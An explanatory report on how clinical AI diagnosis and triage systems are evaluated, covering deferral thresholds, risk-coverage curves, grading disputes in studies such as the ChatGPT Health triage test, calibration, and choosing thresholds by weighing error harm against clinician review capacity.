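In one disputed case, the record was wrong even though no one had made a clinical mistake. The AI consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of the small fatty tags on the outside of the bowel, and the radiology report gave the same diagnosis. The record listed diverticulitis because ICD-9, the coding system the hospital used, had no separate code for epiploic appendagitis. The automated grader therefore marked the AI wrong.

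In another case, the recorded diagnosis was an inflamed gallbladder, but the AI diagnosed pancreatitis because the patient had a very high level of lipase, an enzyme that the pancreas makes. The patient's full record listed pancreatitis as a secondary diagnosis, but the test allowed only one right answer per patient, so the AI got no credit.

The AI was confident in both cases, and Zhang and colleagues think that labels like these account for some of the errors that remain under a strict threshold. They may be right, but 4.4% should not be subtracted from the AI's error rate, because the 181 cases are not a representative sample of the 551. The second round of review deliberately added conditions that were rare in the data, including every remaining case of pneumonia, the hardest condition for all the models.

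Mistakes in the reference answers also matter far more in the smallest cell of the table. If one of the three autonomous errors turned out to be a valid diagnosis, the error rate in the autonomous stream would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%. If one of the 269 correct decisions turned out to be wrong, it would rise to 1.5%. So it is important to check answers marked right as well as those marked wrong, and the blinded review included both. Two physicians later looked at ten confident errors from the published case reports, but the grader had already marked all ten wrong, so their review could raise the AI's score but not lower it.

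Even so, those ten cases are informative because several of them compare a reasonable early diagnosis with one that doctors reached only after further tests. In one, the early diagnosis was a heart attack, but the benchmark recorded Takotsubo syndrome. A hospital testing an AI for first contact should decide beforehand whether "right" means the best diagnosis possible on arrival or the diagnosis at discharge.

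Error rates from different tests may not be comparable for the same reason. The test built from published reports accepted a list of reasonable alternative diagnoses as well as the main one, so its standard was looser than the one used for the 551 cases. Studies of urgency ratings differ even more. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, lists rates of safe triage from 81% to 97.6%. The 81% is the share of cases in which an app's advice agreed with a nurse's. The 97.6% also includes advice that was more cautious than the nurse's and some that was less cautious. These definitions may explain much of the difference between the two figures.

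### ChatGPT Health and tests with no option to defer

Many tests of medical AI require the system to answer every case. Such a test has no deferred row in the table, and its coverage is 100% by design.

A prominent example is a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. It advises people directly on how urgently they need care, with no clinician in between. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, and presented each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious". That produced 960 responses. Each had to name one of four levels:

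- A: no appointment needed, only watching the symptoms at home
- B: an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: a medical assessment in the next day or two
- D: the emergency department, immediately

Three physicians had set the right level for each vignette, or two neighbouring levels where both were reasonable.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, the result that drew the most attention. Press reports differ on this figure. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* correctly reports 52%. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* gives failure rates of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases, but those are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right. The paper's abstract makes this mistake easy, because it prints both numbers in brackets directly after the words "most dangerous failures". The actual failure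 rate for non-urgent cases was 64.8%, all of it over-triage.

The 51.6% also comes from only 64 of the 960 responses, because only four vignettes had D as their single right answer. ChatGPT Health got 33 of the 64 wrong. The four vignettes covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the failure rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health under-triaged none.

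The reference answer for the asthma cases can also be disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating these patients, and their three physicians agreed closely on the triage levels. But a physician who took part in a later replication did not think the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department at once. That is only one physician's opinion, and in the version with test results, ChatGPT Health itself described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing before recommending C, which makes that error harder to excuse.

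Scoring only the required letter also misses differences between responses. In one vignette, about a patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health chose C every time, which the answer key accepted. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. The banner was the product's own way of directing a patient to human help, yet a score based on the letters alone would rate both sets of responses the same.

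According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use. Ramaswamy and colleagues list requiring a single triage level as a limitation, and accept that an open conversation might have produced advice with more caveats. They also argue that real users leave out symptoms, so performance in practice is unlikely to be better.

### How the answer format changes the count

The replication tested what the required letter does. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they ran only the basic version of each vignette. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate varied widely with the format:

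| Vignette | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter, as in the original test | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |

Two other language models scored the free-text answers by converting each one into a letter. For the emergency cases, every answer they scored as under-triage became a C. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose or ketone reading was high. Across all 60 rewritten vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers depended on information of this kind that the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. In the original test, the model was instructed to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask something first.

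These figures do not prove that the models' advice was safe, because each format produced a new response and the advice may have changed along with the scoring. Free text also does not always do worse. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency level in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The group claimed from that experiment that natural conversation rescues performance, but the revised paper withdraws this as a general claim.

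A conditional answer also differs from deferral to a clinician because it leaves the patient to finish the decision, which a patient without a glucose meter may be unable to do.

In May 2026, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked more closely at what happens to such answers when a grader has to turn them into one letter. They used the same vignettes with three smaller open-weight models. For a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure, Google's Gemma 3 12B advised the emergency department if the reading was above 180/120, a clinic that day or the next if it was between 140 and 180, and a visit within one to two weeks if it was lower. Both graders, again language models, reduced this to B, a visit in the next few weeks. The answer key accepted only C or D, so on that label the answer was an under-triage. (The paper's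 main text nevertheless says that all of this model's conditional answers counted as correct.)

When the researchers allowed a fifth label, "deferred", both graders applied it to the same 4 of this model's 60 answers, and a physician thought three of the four deferrals were appropriate. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 65.0% with one grader and 66.7% with the other, because "deferred" was never the right answer in the key. The second grader marked only those four answers as deferred, and 40 of the other 56 (71.4%) were right. So the apparent fall came from counting deferrals as errors. Accuracy without the deferred answers was close to the original 71.7%, which suggests that these deferrals did little to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, although four cases are too few to be sure.

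Requiring models to answer with a letter does not fully explain the difference between formats. Free text raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10. Most answers that changed moved by one level of urgency, and few were deferrals. Measurements of the models' internal activity suggested that the format mainly affected the selection of an answer rather than the processing of the case, but these measurements were correlational and did not establish a cause.

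A simple improvement is to count answers that contain no decision as a separate category. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 comparison of three chatbots on respiratory questions, does this and counts such answers as neither under-triage nor over-triage. Of 150 responses from each chatbot, 2 from ChatGPT-5.5, 3 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6 from Grok 4.1 contained no explicit recommendation.

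That is enough to calculate coverage, but to divide the deferred row into right and wrong, the evaluator also needs the answer the AI would have given. In the main simulation, this answer is recorded because the agent always makes a diagnosis before a separate rule decides where the case goes. A chatbot that defers in its own words leaves no such answer. An evaluator can ask it for a best guess in a separate run, but the experiments with answer formats suggest that how the evaluator asks may change the guess.

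## What changes when the deferral threshold is made stricter

A stricter threshold sends more cases to clinicians. To make its effect easier to follow, suppose for now that reviewers never make a mistake and see every deferred case in time. The AI's errors on deferred cases then do patients no harm, and the only wrong diagnoses left are in the cases it handles alone. Real reviewers miss some of the AI's errors and overrule some of its correct answers, which can reverse the benefit of deferring more cases.

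### The curve of error rate against coverage

Evaluators can show the effect of every possible threshold on one graph, the risk-coverage curve. They rank the test cases by routing signal, highest first, and suppose that the AI settles only the top case, then the top two, and so on through all n cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the calculation at each step i:

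coverage = i ÷ n

error rate = (wrong answers among the top i cases) ÷ i

A risk-coverage curve plots coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis, so a stricter threshold corresponds to a point further left. The right-hand end of the curve is the same for every signal, because at full coverage the AI settles every case. In the main simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the error rate at that end is 9.4% (52 errors in 551 cases). A threshold of 0.90 on agreement between runs lowers coverage to 49.4% and the error rate to 1.1%. The curve's "risk" is only this error rate, which does not measure how much harm each error does.

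*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats the curve as the entire performance profile of a classifier that can decline to answer. Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is roughly the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. But the average includes levels of coverage that no hospital would choose, so a signal with a smaller area can still perform worse at the threshold in use. The area also depends on how researchers combine their data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that pooling the results of five separately calibrated test rounds can give a noticeably different area from averaging the areas from each round.

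### Fewer errors, but not always a lower error rate

Every case that passes a threshold of 0.95 also passes one of 0.90. Making the threshold stricter can therefore take cases away from the AI but cannot give it new ones, so the number of autonomous errors cannot rise. This holds however poor the signal is, provided that the AI's answers and the scores do not change.

The error rate can rise when the threshold is made stricter. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines this rate as the autonomous errors per case seen, divided by coverage. A stricter threshold reduces both numbers, so the rate rises if coverage falls by a larger proportion than errors do. The invented figures below are for an AI that gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and they compare a signal that ranks the cases well with one that ranks them badly.

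| Cases the AI settles | Errors with good ranking | Errors with bad ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 50 | 2 (4%) | 8 (16%) |
| 10 | 0 (0%) | 3 (30%) |

With the bad signal, the strictest threshold leaves fewer wrong diagnoses than before, but each patient the AI still handles alone is three times as likely to get one. A signal that ranks cases at random would keep the error rate among these patients at about 10% at every threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses this constant rate as its baseline. In general, a stricter threshold lowers the error rate among the cases the AI handles alone only if the newly deferred cases have a higher error rate than that group had before the change.

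Even a fairly good signal can be close to flat at strict thresholds. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the agreement rule from Zhang and colleagues with three other language models on 546 emergency admissions to the same Boston hospital. About a fifth of these patients had one of five diseases not included in the original test.

| Language model | Errors at 0.90 | Errors at 0.95 |
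|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 in 300 cases (4.0%) | 5 in 205 cases (2.4%) |
| GLM-5 | 7 in 343 cases (2.0%) | 5 in 253 cases (2.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 in 322 cases (1.6%) | 3 in 206 cases (1.5%) |

With GLM-5, the stricter threshold deferred another 90 cases, and the AI had misdiagnosed two of them. That error rate of 2.2% is barely above the 2.0% for the whole stream, so using the signal to select these cases was little better than selecting them at random. The hospital would have had two fewer wrong diagnoses, but an unreviewed diagnosis would have been no more likely to be correct than before.

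### The price of each error removed

The price of a stricter threshold is the number of extra reviews for each autonomous error it removes:

reviews per error removed = newly deferred cases ÷ errors among them

In the main simulation, a threshold of 0.90 defers 279 cases and intercepts 49 errors, or about 6 reviews per error. Reviewing the other 272 cases as well would intercept the last 3 errors, at about 91 reviews each. If clinicians reviewed cases in random order, they would need about 11 reviews per error throughout. With a good signal, clinicians find the first errors in few reviews, and the last errors take many more largely because so few remain.

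The figure of 91 reviews per error is very uncertain. With 3 errors in 272 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.4% to 3.2%, using the same Wilson method as Zhang and colleagues. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 30 to 270 reviews per error.

The decision to tighten the threshold further should depend on the number of reviews per error in the next step, not on the average of 6 across all 279 reviews. The cases with the lowest scores probably contain the most errors, so errors will have been rarer among the last reviews needed to reach 0.90 than among the first. For the move from 0.90 to 0.95, the counts from Bao and colleagues give about 14 reviews per error with GPT-OSS-120B, 45 with GLM-5 and 58 with Claude Sonnet 5. The last two figures each rest on only two errors, but they suggest that the number of reviews per error rises well before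 the AI has no cases left to handle. Whether one error justifies 58 reviews depends on what the error would do to the patient and what else the reviewers could be doing.

### What a better signal saves

Two signals can leave the same number of errors but require very different numbers of clinician reviews. In the main simulation, token probability at 0.98 left about as many autonomous errors as agreement at 0.90, but it sent about 427 cases to clinicians instead of 279. The 148 extra reviews did not reduce errors, so the average was about 9 reviews per error instead of about 6.

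If the signal is weak, a hospital may not reach its accuracy target at any threshold. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 551-case test with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, which was right in 84.0% of cases overall. Its diagnoses were right in 98.9% of the half of cases with the highest agreement, compared with 89.8% of the half with the highest token probability. At a required accuracy of 98% in the autonomous stream, the model could settle 61.3% of cases using agreement but none using token probability. Some of the diagnoses with the highest token probabilities were wrong, so a stricter threshold could not separate them from the right ones.

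The paper's own signal needs only one run. After the consultation, the software hides the diagnosis and reasoning and asks the same model to rate, on a five-level scale, whether the collected findings are sufficient for a diagnosis. The score is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the five levels. In the half of cases with the highest scores, 98.9% of diagnoses were right, which matched the result from using agreement between runs. At the 98% target, the signal allowed 59.5% coverage. It used about a fifth of the computing that agreement requires.

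Qiu and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. It gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases. With so many ties, a small change in the threshold can send a large group of patients to clinicians or none at all. If the software breaks ties at random, coverage at 98% accuracy could range from 39.6% to 60.4%.

### Why errors do not reach zero

Zhang and colleagues tested a range of agreement thresholds. Autonomous errors fell as the threshold became stricter, but some remained at every threshold they tried. In Bao and colleagues' results with GLM-5, even the cases with the highest agreement score included an error, so only deferring every case would have left no autonomous errors.

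Two physicians reviewed ten confident errors for Zhang and colleagues, and their review helps explain why such errors persist. All ten had agreement scores of at least 0.85 and came from VivaBench, the set of harder cases from published reports. The physicians judged whether each error mattered clinically, why the model had appeared so confident, and what missing or later evidence would have changed its answer.

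Some mistakes were stable, meaning that the model gave the same familiar diagnosis in every run, as it did with multiple myeloma. In another case, the model diagnosed POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder that damages the nerves, when the patient had metallosis, in which metal debris from an implant harms the body. A stricter threshold will defer many correct diagnoses with slightly lower scores before it defers a mistake like this.

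An agreement score can flag a case that the model gets wrong in every run, as long as the wrong answers differ. Qiu and colleagues ran their small model five times on each of 225 VivaBench cases, and it was wrong all five times in 31 of them. In 23 of those 31, it gave five different wrong diagnoses, so an agreement threshold can catch them. Errors that the model repeats are the dangerous ones, because they raise the agreement score and can keep a case from being deferred to human review.

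In several of the ten cases, the dispute was about when anyone could have known the answer. The model diagnosed acute pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart, in a patient whose doctors later confirmed tuberculosis. In another, it diagnosed a fracture just above the elbow, while the reference answer was reset osmostat, a condition in which the body keeps its sodium unusually low. When the patient arrived, even a perfect reviewer might have given the same answer as the AI. Sending the case for review would have removed an autonomous error from the count without changing what happened to the patient that day.

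The reference answer can also be wrong or too narrow, as with the patient whose bowel condition had no code of its own. *Building a Digital Clinical Team*, an account of an AI project at Massachusetts General Hospital, reports that independent experts found the AI's reasoning clinically appropriate in 44% of the cases first counted as misses. The remaining errors can still be harmful. Zhang and colleagues describe some of the ten VivaBench errors as concerning, with the potential to misdirect care.

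The four confident errors Bao and colleagues investigated were similarly mixed. At each step, their agent, Decision2Care, assigns a probability to every option on a list, and after a single run it gives a confidence score for its diagnosis. It does not write out its reasoning. With a threshold of 0.70, it settled 269 of the 546 cases and got 4 wrong, all in patients with gallbladder, bile duct or pancreas problems. Because each run takes only a few seconds, the researchers could remove one result and rerun the diagnosis.

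In all four cases, the agent's confidence rose from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when a single imaging report arrived. Without that report, the agent gave the right diagnosis in three of the four. One of those three was again a question of timing, because the patient had a CT scan the day after surgery to remove an inflamed gallbladder. The agent diagnosed the bleeding shown on the scan, while the reference answer was the original inflammation. In the fourth case, the agent had diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder in a patient with pancreatitis and had never ordered the pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers added the test result, the diagnosis stayed wrong but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. A rule requiring that test before the agent could settle such a case might have caught the error without making the threshold stricter for other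 cases.

Missing information can also lead a model to make the same mistake repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues tested an AI on 181 patients with one of two types of liver cancer, confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. The AI decided the half of cases that scored highest for sufficient evidence. With complete records, 98.9% of those diagnoses were right. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions but kept their descriptions of the scans, the figure fell to 94.5%, and with no imaging at all it fell to 84.6%. Running the model five times did not solve the problem, because several of the wrong diagnoses recurred consistently. Repeated runs had helped with an error that was not consistent. In a patient with gallstones and an ambiguous ultrasound, the model missed the inflamed gallbladder in its first run but recognised it in the other four.

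### A threshold belongs to one configuration

A threshold of 0.90 has a meaning only for the software that produced the score. Zhang and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.90 and changed the number of runs:

| Runs per case | Coverage | Cases settled alone | Autonomous errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 285 | 7 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 49.4% | 272 | 3 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 46.3% | 255 | 1 | 99.6% |

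An unsure model is more likely to give conflicting answers over more runs, so a mistake that happens to appear in three runs in a row may well not appear in ten. Going from five runs to ten removed two errors and added 17 reviews, or about 9 reviews per error. Reviewing everything to find the last three errors would take an average of 91 reviews per error. The numbers are small, and ten runs use about twice as much computing as five, but a hospital that wants fewer autonomous errors should consider using a better score before making the threshold on the old one stricter.

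Replacing the sentence encoder, the small model that compares the diagnoses, changed the effect of a given threshold the most. At 0.85, coverage was 62.6% with the encoder MiniLM, 63.7% with MPNet and 73.9% with BGE. Switching from MiniLM to BGE would have left about 62 more patients without review, and accuracy among the unreviewed cases did not improve to compensate. Encoders differ in how similar they rate the same two phrases, so a threshold of 0.85 can require closer agreement with one encoder than with another. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the language model chooses its words, also shifted the results. The hospital's records would not show any of these changes as a change of policy, because the threshold would be the same.

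The effect of a given threshold also depends on the language model. At the published threshold of 0.90, the three models tested by Bao and colleagues decided 54.9% to 62.8% of cases without deferral, with error rates of 1.6% to 4.0%. Zhang and colleagues had reported 49.4% of cases decided and a 1.1% error rate with their own model. Some of this difference may come from the added diseases, but a hospital that copied the threshold from the earlier results and used GPT-OSS-120B would have seen far more errors than it expected.

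### A threshold also belongs to one mix of patients

The VivaBench results show most clearly the risk of applying a threshold to harder cases. The best result there came from the language model Qwen-3.5 with an agreement threshold of 0.85, and about one in ten unreviewed diagnoses was still wrong. Reviewing all the cases that the AI settled alone would have taken only about 10 reviews per error, compared with 91 in the main simulation, so the argument for leaving these cases to the AI is much weaker.

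Qiu and colleagues tested three models on 274 VivaBench cases. When the AI settled the top half of cases, accuracy was 55.5% with the small model and 86.1% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much more capable model. When the AI settled only the top fifth, all three models still fell short of 95%.

Even among common emergencies, a low error rate can depend on one disease that is easy to diagnose. Decision2Care correctly decided 130 of the 148 appendicitis cases without human review. These were almost half of the cases it decided alone, although only 27% of all patients had appendicitis. Without them, the AI would have decided 139 of the remaining 398 cases, and the same 4 errors would have been 2.9% of its decisions instead of 1.5%. A hospital that sends its obvious appendicitis cases straight to the surgeons should expect results closer to these figures.

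Qiu and colleagues varied the mix of cancers in their liver cancer data. In the 181 patients with complete records, every case that the AI settled alone was hepatocellular carcinoma, the more common of the two cancers. The researchers then built a set of 514 patients with many more cases of the other type, intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma. Accuracy on the half that the AI settled fell from 98.9% to 88.3%. In simulated groups with between 5% and 49% of the rarer cancer, accuracy fell steadily as its share rose. The AI still settled half the cases in each group, so monitoring coverage would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

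Other measures can also shift between testing and practice. MGH reports that its system's sensitivity fell from 91% in a balanced test set to 62% at the disease's real prevalence. Prevalence alone should not change sensitivity, so the cases in the two sets presumably differed in other ways, such as how obvious the disease was.

A deferral signal that responds to missing evidence gives some protection when patient information gets worse. When Bao and colleagues withheld the patient's history, Decision2Care's overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. At the same threshold, coverage (the share of cases it settled alone) fell from 49.7% to 35.1%, and 97.5% of the diagnoses it still settled alone were right. The protection was weaker when the evidence was false. Replacing the decisive test results with normal findings cut overall accuracy to 22.2% and coverage to 4.2%, and about one in six of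 the remaining autonomous diagnoses was wrong.

The same threshold can also work differently for different patients in one hospital. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in older patients than in younger adults in both sets of hospital data. Their exploratory results at a fixed threshold showed the same pattern, though they could not tell whether the cause was the model, the records or the complexity of the cases. A hospital can check for this by drawing a separate curve for each age group, but it would need a much larger test set, because three autonomous errors are too few to compare across groups.

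## Choosing a threshold when errors differ in harm and reviewers are few

A stricter threshold uses clinicians' time to prevent unreviewed errors, so anyone choosing a threshold has to weigh one against the other. Assume again that reviewers never make a mistake and see every case in time. Let p be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, H the harm of an error and c the cost of a review, with H and c in the same unit. Leaving the case to the AI has an expected harm of p × H, and sending it to a clinician costs c. The AI should settle the case alone if

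p × H < c, which is the same as p < c ÷ H

Suppose a hospital decides that one error is as bad as 100 reviews. The limit is then 1 ÷ 100, so the AI settles every case with a chance of error below 1%. At 0.4%, skipping the review saves one review and adds expected harm equal to 0.4 of a review. At 3%, the expected harm equals three reviews, so a clinician should look at the case.

In the main simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the AI got 3 of its 272 autonomous cases (1.1%) wrong. At a weight of 100, those three errors count as much as 300 reviews, so reviewing all 272 cases would have been slightly better than leaving them all to the AI. Reviewing only some of them might have been better still, because 1.1% is an average and many of the cases probably had a lower chance of error.

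### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only if the stated chance of error is calibrated, so that the AI is wrong in 1% of the cases given a 1% chance of error:

P(AI wrong | stated chance of error = p) = p

Suppose the software states a 0.5% chance of error for cases in which the AI is wrong 2% of the time. With a weight of 100, the AI would settle all of these cases, although each carries an expected harm equivalent to two reviews. The AUC does not detect this fault because it depends only on the order of the cases. Halving every stated chance of error would leave the AUC unchanged, but would move every case originally stated at between 1% and 2% into the autonomous stream.

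Many routing signals are not probabilities. An agreement score of 0.90 does not mean a 10% chance of error, and in the main simulation the AI was wrong in only 1.1% of the cases that scored 0.90 or more. To apply the cost rule, a hospital has to convert scores into chances of error. It can do this by grouping past cases by score and calculating the error rate in each group.

A change in how common the disease is can also spoil the calibration. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, used a simple correction for this. Their software predicts the risk that a patient will have a serious event, so if the AI clears the patient, the predicted risk is also its chance of error. The correction shifts every prediction by the same amount b on the log-odds scale:

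corrected risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(z + b)), where z = log[risk ÷ (1 − risk)]

The researchers choose b so that the average corrected risk equals the event rate in a small local sample. With b = −1, a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 14%. This makes the average right for that sample, but it cannot fix a model that overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others.

### Errors that differ in harm

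A single value of H treats a missed emergency like a needless referral. If the AI can make several kinds of error, each with its own probability and harm, the rule becomes

p₁ × H₁ + p₂ × H₂ + p₃ × H₃ + … < c

A hospital might give a missed emergency the same weight as 1,000 human reviews, a delayed cancer diagnosis the weight of 200, and a needless referral the weight of 5. It might also use one threshold for sudden complaints, such as chest pain, and another for long-standing ones, such as weight loss. In the invented figures below, setting A is stricter about sudden complaints and setting B is stricter about long-standing ones. Both settings defer the same number of cases and leave ten errors in the cases the AI handles without review.

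| Error | Weight in reviews | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Delayed cancer | 200 | 6 | 1 |
| Needless referral | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| All errors | | 10 | 10 |
| Total harm in reviews | | 2,215 | 3,230 |

Setting B does almost 50% more harm than setting A, which comparing error rates would not show. But this result depends on the weights, and setting B would be the better choice if a missed emergency counted as fewer than about 490 reviews.

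Even an error given the smallest weight matters when it is common. *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, a 2024 paper, reports that more than half of people who have ten screening mammograms get at least one false alarm, and more than a fifth have an unnecessary biopsy. It estimates the cost in the United States at about $2.8 billion a year.

### How well people agree about harm

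Harm is hard to grade consistently. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited seven AI systems on 300 cases, most of them real hospital admissions. The study replayed each case in steps and asked the AI at each step what it would do, using only the information available by then. Raters scored the potential harm of each decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and decisions that scored 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe. The scores describe harm that could foreseeably occur if someone followed the AI's advice, not actual injuries.

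A language model scored every decision. Three people with clinical backgrounds also independently scored a sample of 1,372 decisions. The researchers used the median of the three scores unless they were far apart, in which case a senior physician decided the score.

The automated judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Even when the judge rated the harm as severe, the clinicians rated it lower 71% of the time. Their agreement on whether a decision was potentially unsafe had a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

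The clinicians' figure is not a firm standard either. In a separate pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly on whether the potential harm was at least moderate (kappa = 0.16). According to Chen and colleagues, clinicians differ over which omissions count, how long a delay is acceptable and where moderate harm becomes severe.

A hospital that weighted every potentially unsafe decision equally would estimate roughly twice as much expected harm using the automated judge as using clinicians. Doubling H in the cost rule halves the permitted chance of error, for example from 1% to 0.5%. A hospital should therefore record who set its weights and check whether other plausible weights would change its threshold, as they changed the choice between settings A and B.

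The audit also found potentially unsafe decisions that a count of wrong diagnoses would miss. In cases from the Chinese teaching hospital, which supplied 96 of the total, 55.2% of the AI runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one such decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. A "correct autonomous decision" can therefore still have a harm greater than zero if the AI also orders tests or starts treatment.

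### A target predictive value at each edge of a middle band

When the AI decides cases with low or high scores and clinicians review those in between, the hospital can choose the two thresholds by setting a minimum predictive value for each of the AI's decisions. For example, it might require that 99% of the patients the AI clears are healthy and that 95% of those it reports as ill have the disease. It then uses past cases to find the lower and upper thresholds that meet these targets.

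*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) applies this layout to recorded mammogram readings. It counts cases below the lower edge as negative and cases above the upper edge as positive, keeps the radiologists' readings for the rest, and recalculates the overall result. The combination could outperform radiologists alone even where the AI was no better than they were. Where the AI was much better, the combination greatly outperformed radiologists, although sometimes no combination beat the AI alone. These projections assume that radiologists would read the middle band exactly as they did before.

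Clinicians already know predictive values, and setting a separate target for each edge accounts for the difference between a false alarm and a missed disease. However, a target for the whole cleared group can hide a high rate of missed disease near the edge. Suppose the 900 lowest-scoring patients include one who is ill and the next 100 include nine. Together, 99% of the 1,000 are healthy, so the group meets a 99% target. Yet almost one in ten of the last 100 is ill. If one missed case is weighted as equal to 100 reviews, reviewing those 100 patients would prevent harm equal to 900 reviews. The hospital should therefore also check the target on the cases nearest the edge. For those cases, requiring 99% to be healthy is equivalent to weighting a missed case as 100 reviews.

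A target can also be meaningless when the disease is rare. Clearing every mammogram in the data from Bernstein and colleagues would meet a 99% target.

### Maximum expected utility

The second method states the weights openly and chooses the threshold with the lowest total cost:

total cost = number of reviews + sum of (errors of each kind × their weight in reviews)

The test of GPT-OSS-120B by Bao and colleagues provides real counts for an example. Of 546 cases, the model settled 300 with 12 errors at an agreement threshold of 0.90, and 205 with 5 errors at 0.95. If all errors have the same weight and reviewers are perfect, the total costs in reviews are:

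| Weight of one error | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 366 | 391 | 546 |
| 20 reviews | 486 | 441 | 546 |
| 100 reviews | 1,446 | 841 | 546 |

At a weight of 100, neither threshold is worth using, and the hospital would do better without an autonomous stream.

This method uses more of the relevant information than the others, but it needs weights that people may not accept. Bernstein and colleagues object that relative utilities are hard to define and then hard to justify economically or ethically. The disagreement among clinicians in the harm audit supports this objection. However, a hospital's choice of threshold implies a weight even if the hospital refuses to state one. Anyone who chooses 0.90 over 0.95 in this example accepts seven more errors to save 95 reviews, which makes sense only if preventing an error is worth less than about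 14 reviews.

### A fixed review capacity

Some hospitals will start from the number of cases their staff can review. If clinicians have time for 30 cases a day, the software ranks the day's cases by expected harm, p × H, and defers the top 30.

When reviewers are few, a case needs a higher chance of error to justify review, because time spent on one patient is no longer available for another. Suppose one error counts as much as 100 reviews. With enough reviewers, any case with more than a 1% chance of error would be worth reviewing. But if reviewers can take only 30 cases, and the 30th when ranked by expected harm has an expected harm equal to 2.5 reviews, the threshold rises to 2.5%. Reviewing a case below that threshold would mean leaving out one with greater expected harm.

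Sending a fixed number of cases to review keeps the queue manageable, but it makes patients' risk depend on how busy the hospital is. If clinicians review 30 cases, the AI settles 70 when 100 patients arrive and 120 when 150 arrive, including some that a clinician would have seen on a quieter day. A hospital could guard against this by setting a maximum chance of error that applies however long the queue is, and calling in more reviewers when too many cases exceed it.

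Assigning cases becomes more complicated when reviewers differ in skill and hours. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this problem called DeCCaF. One model estimates the probability of each possible answer, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about the case. An optimiser then assigns cases in batches to minimise the expected loss from errors without exceeding any reviewer's capacity. The operator can change the capacities daily without retraining the models, and the training data need only one reviewer's decision per case.

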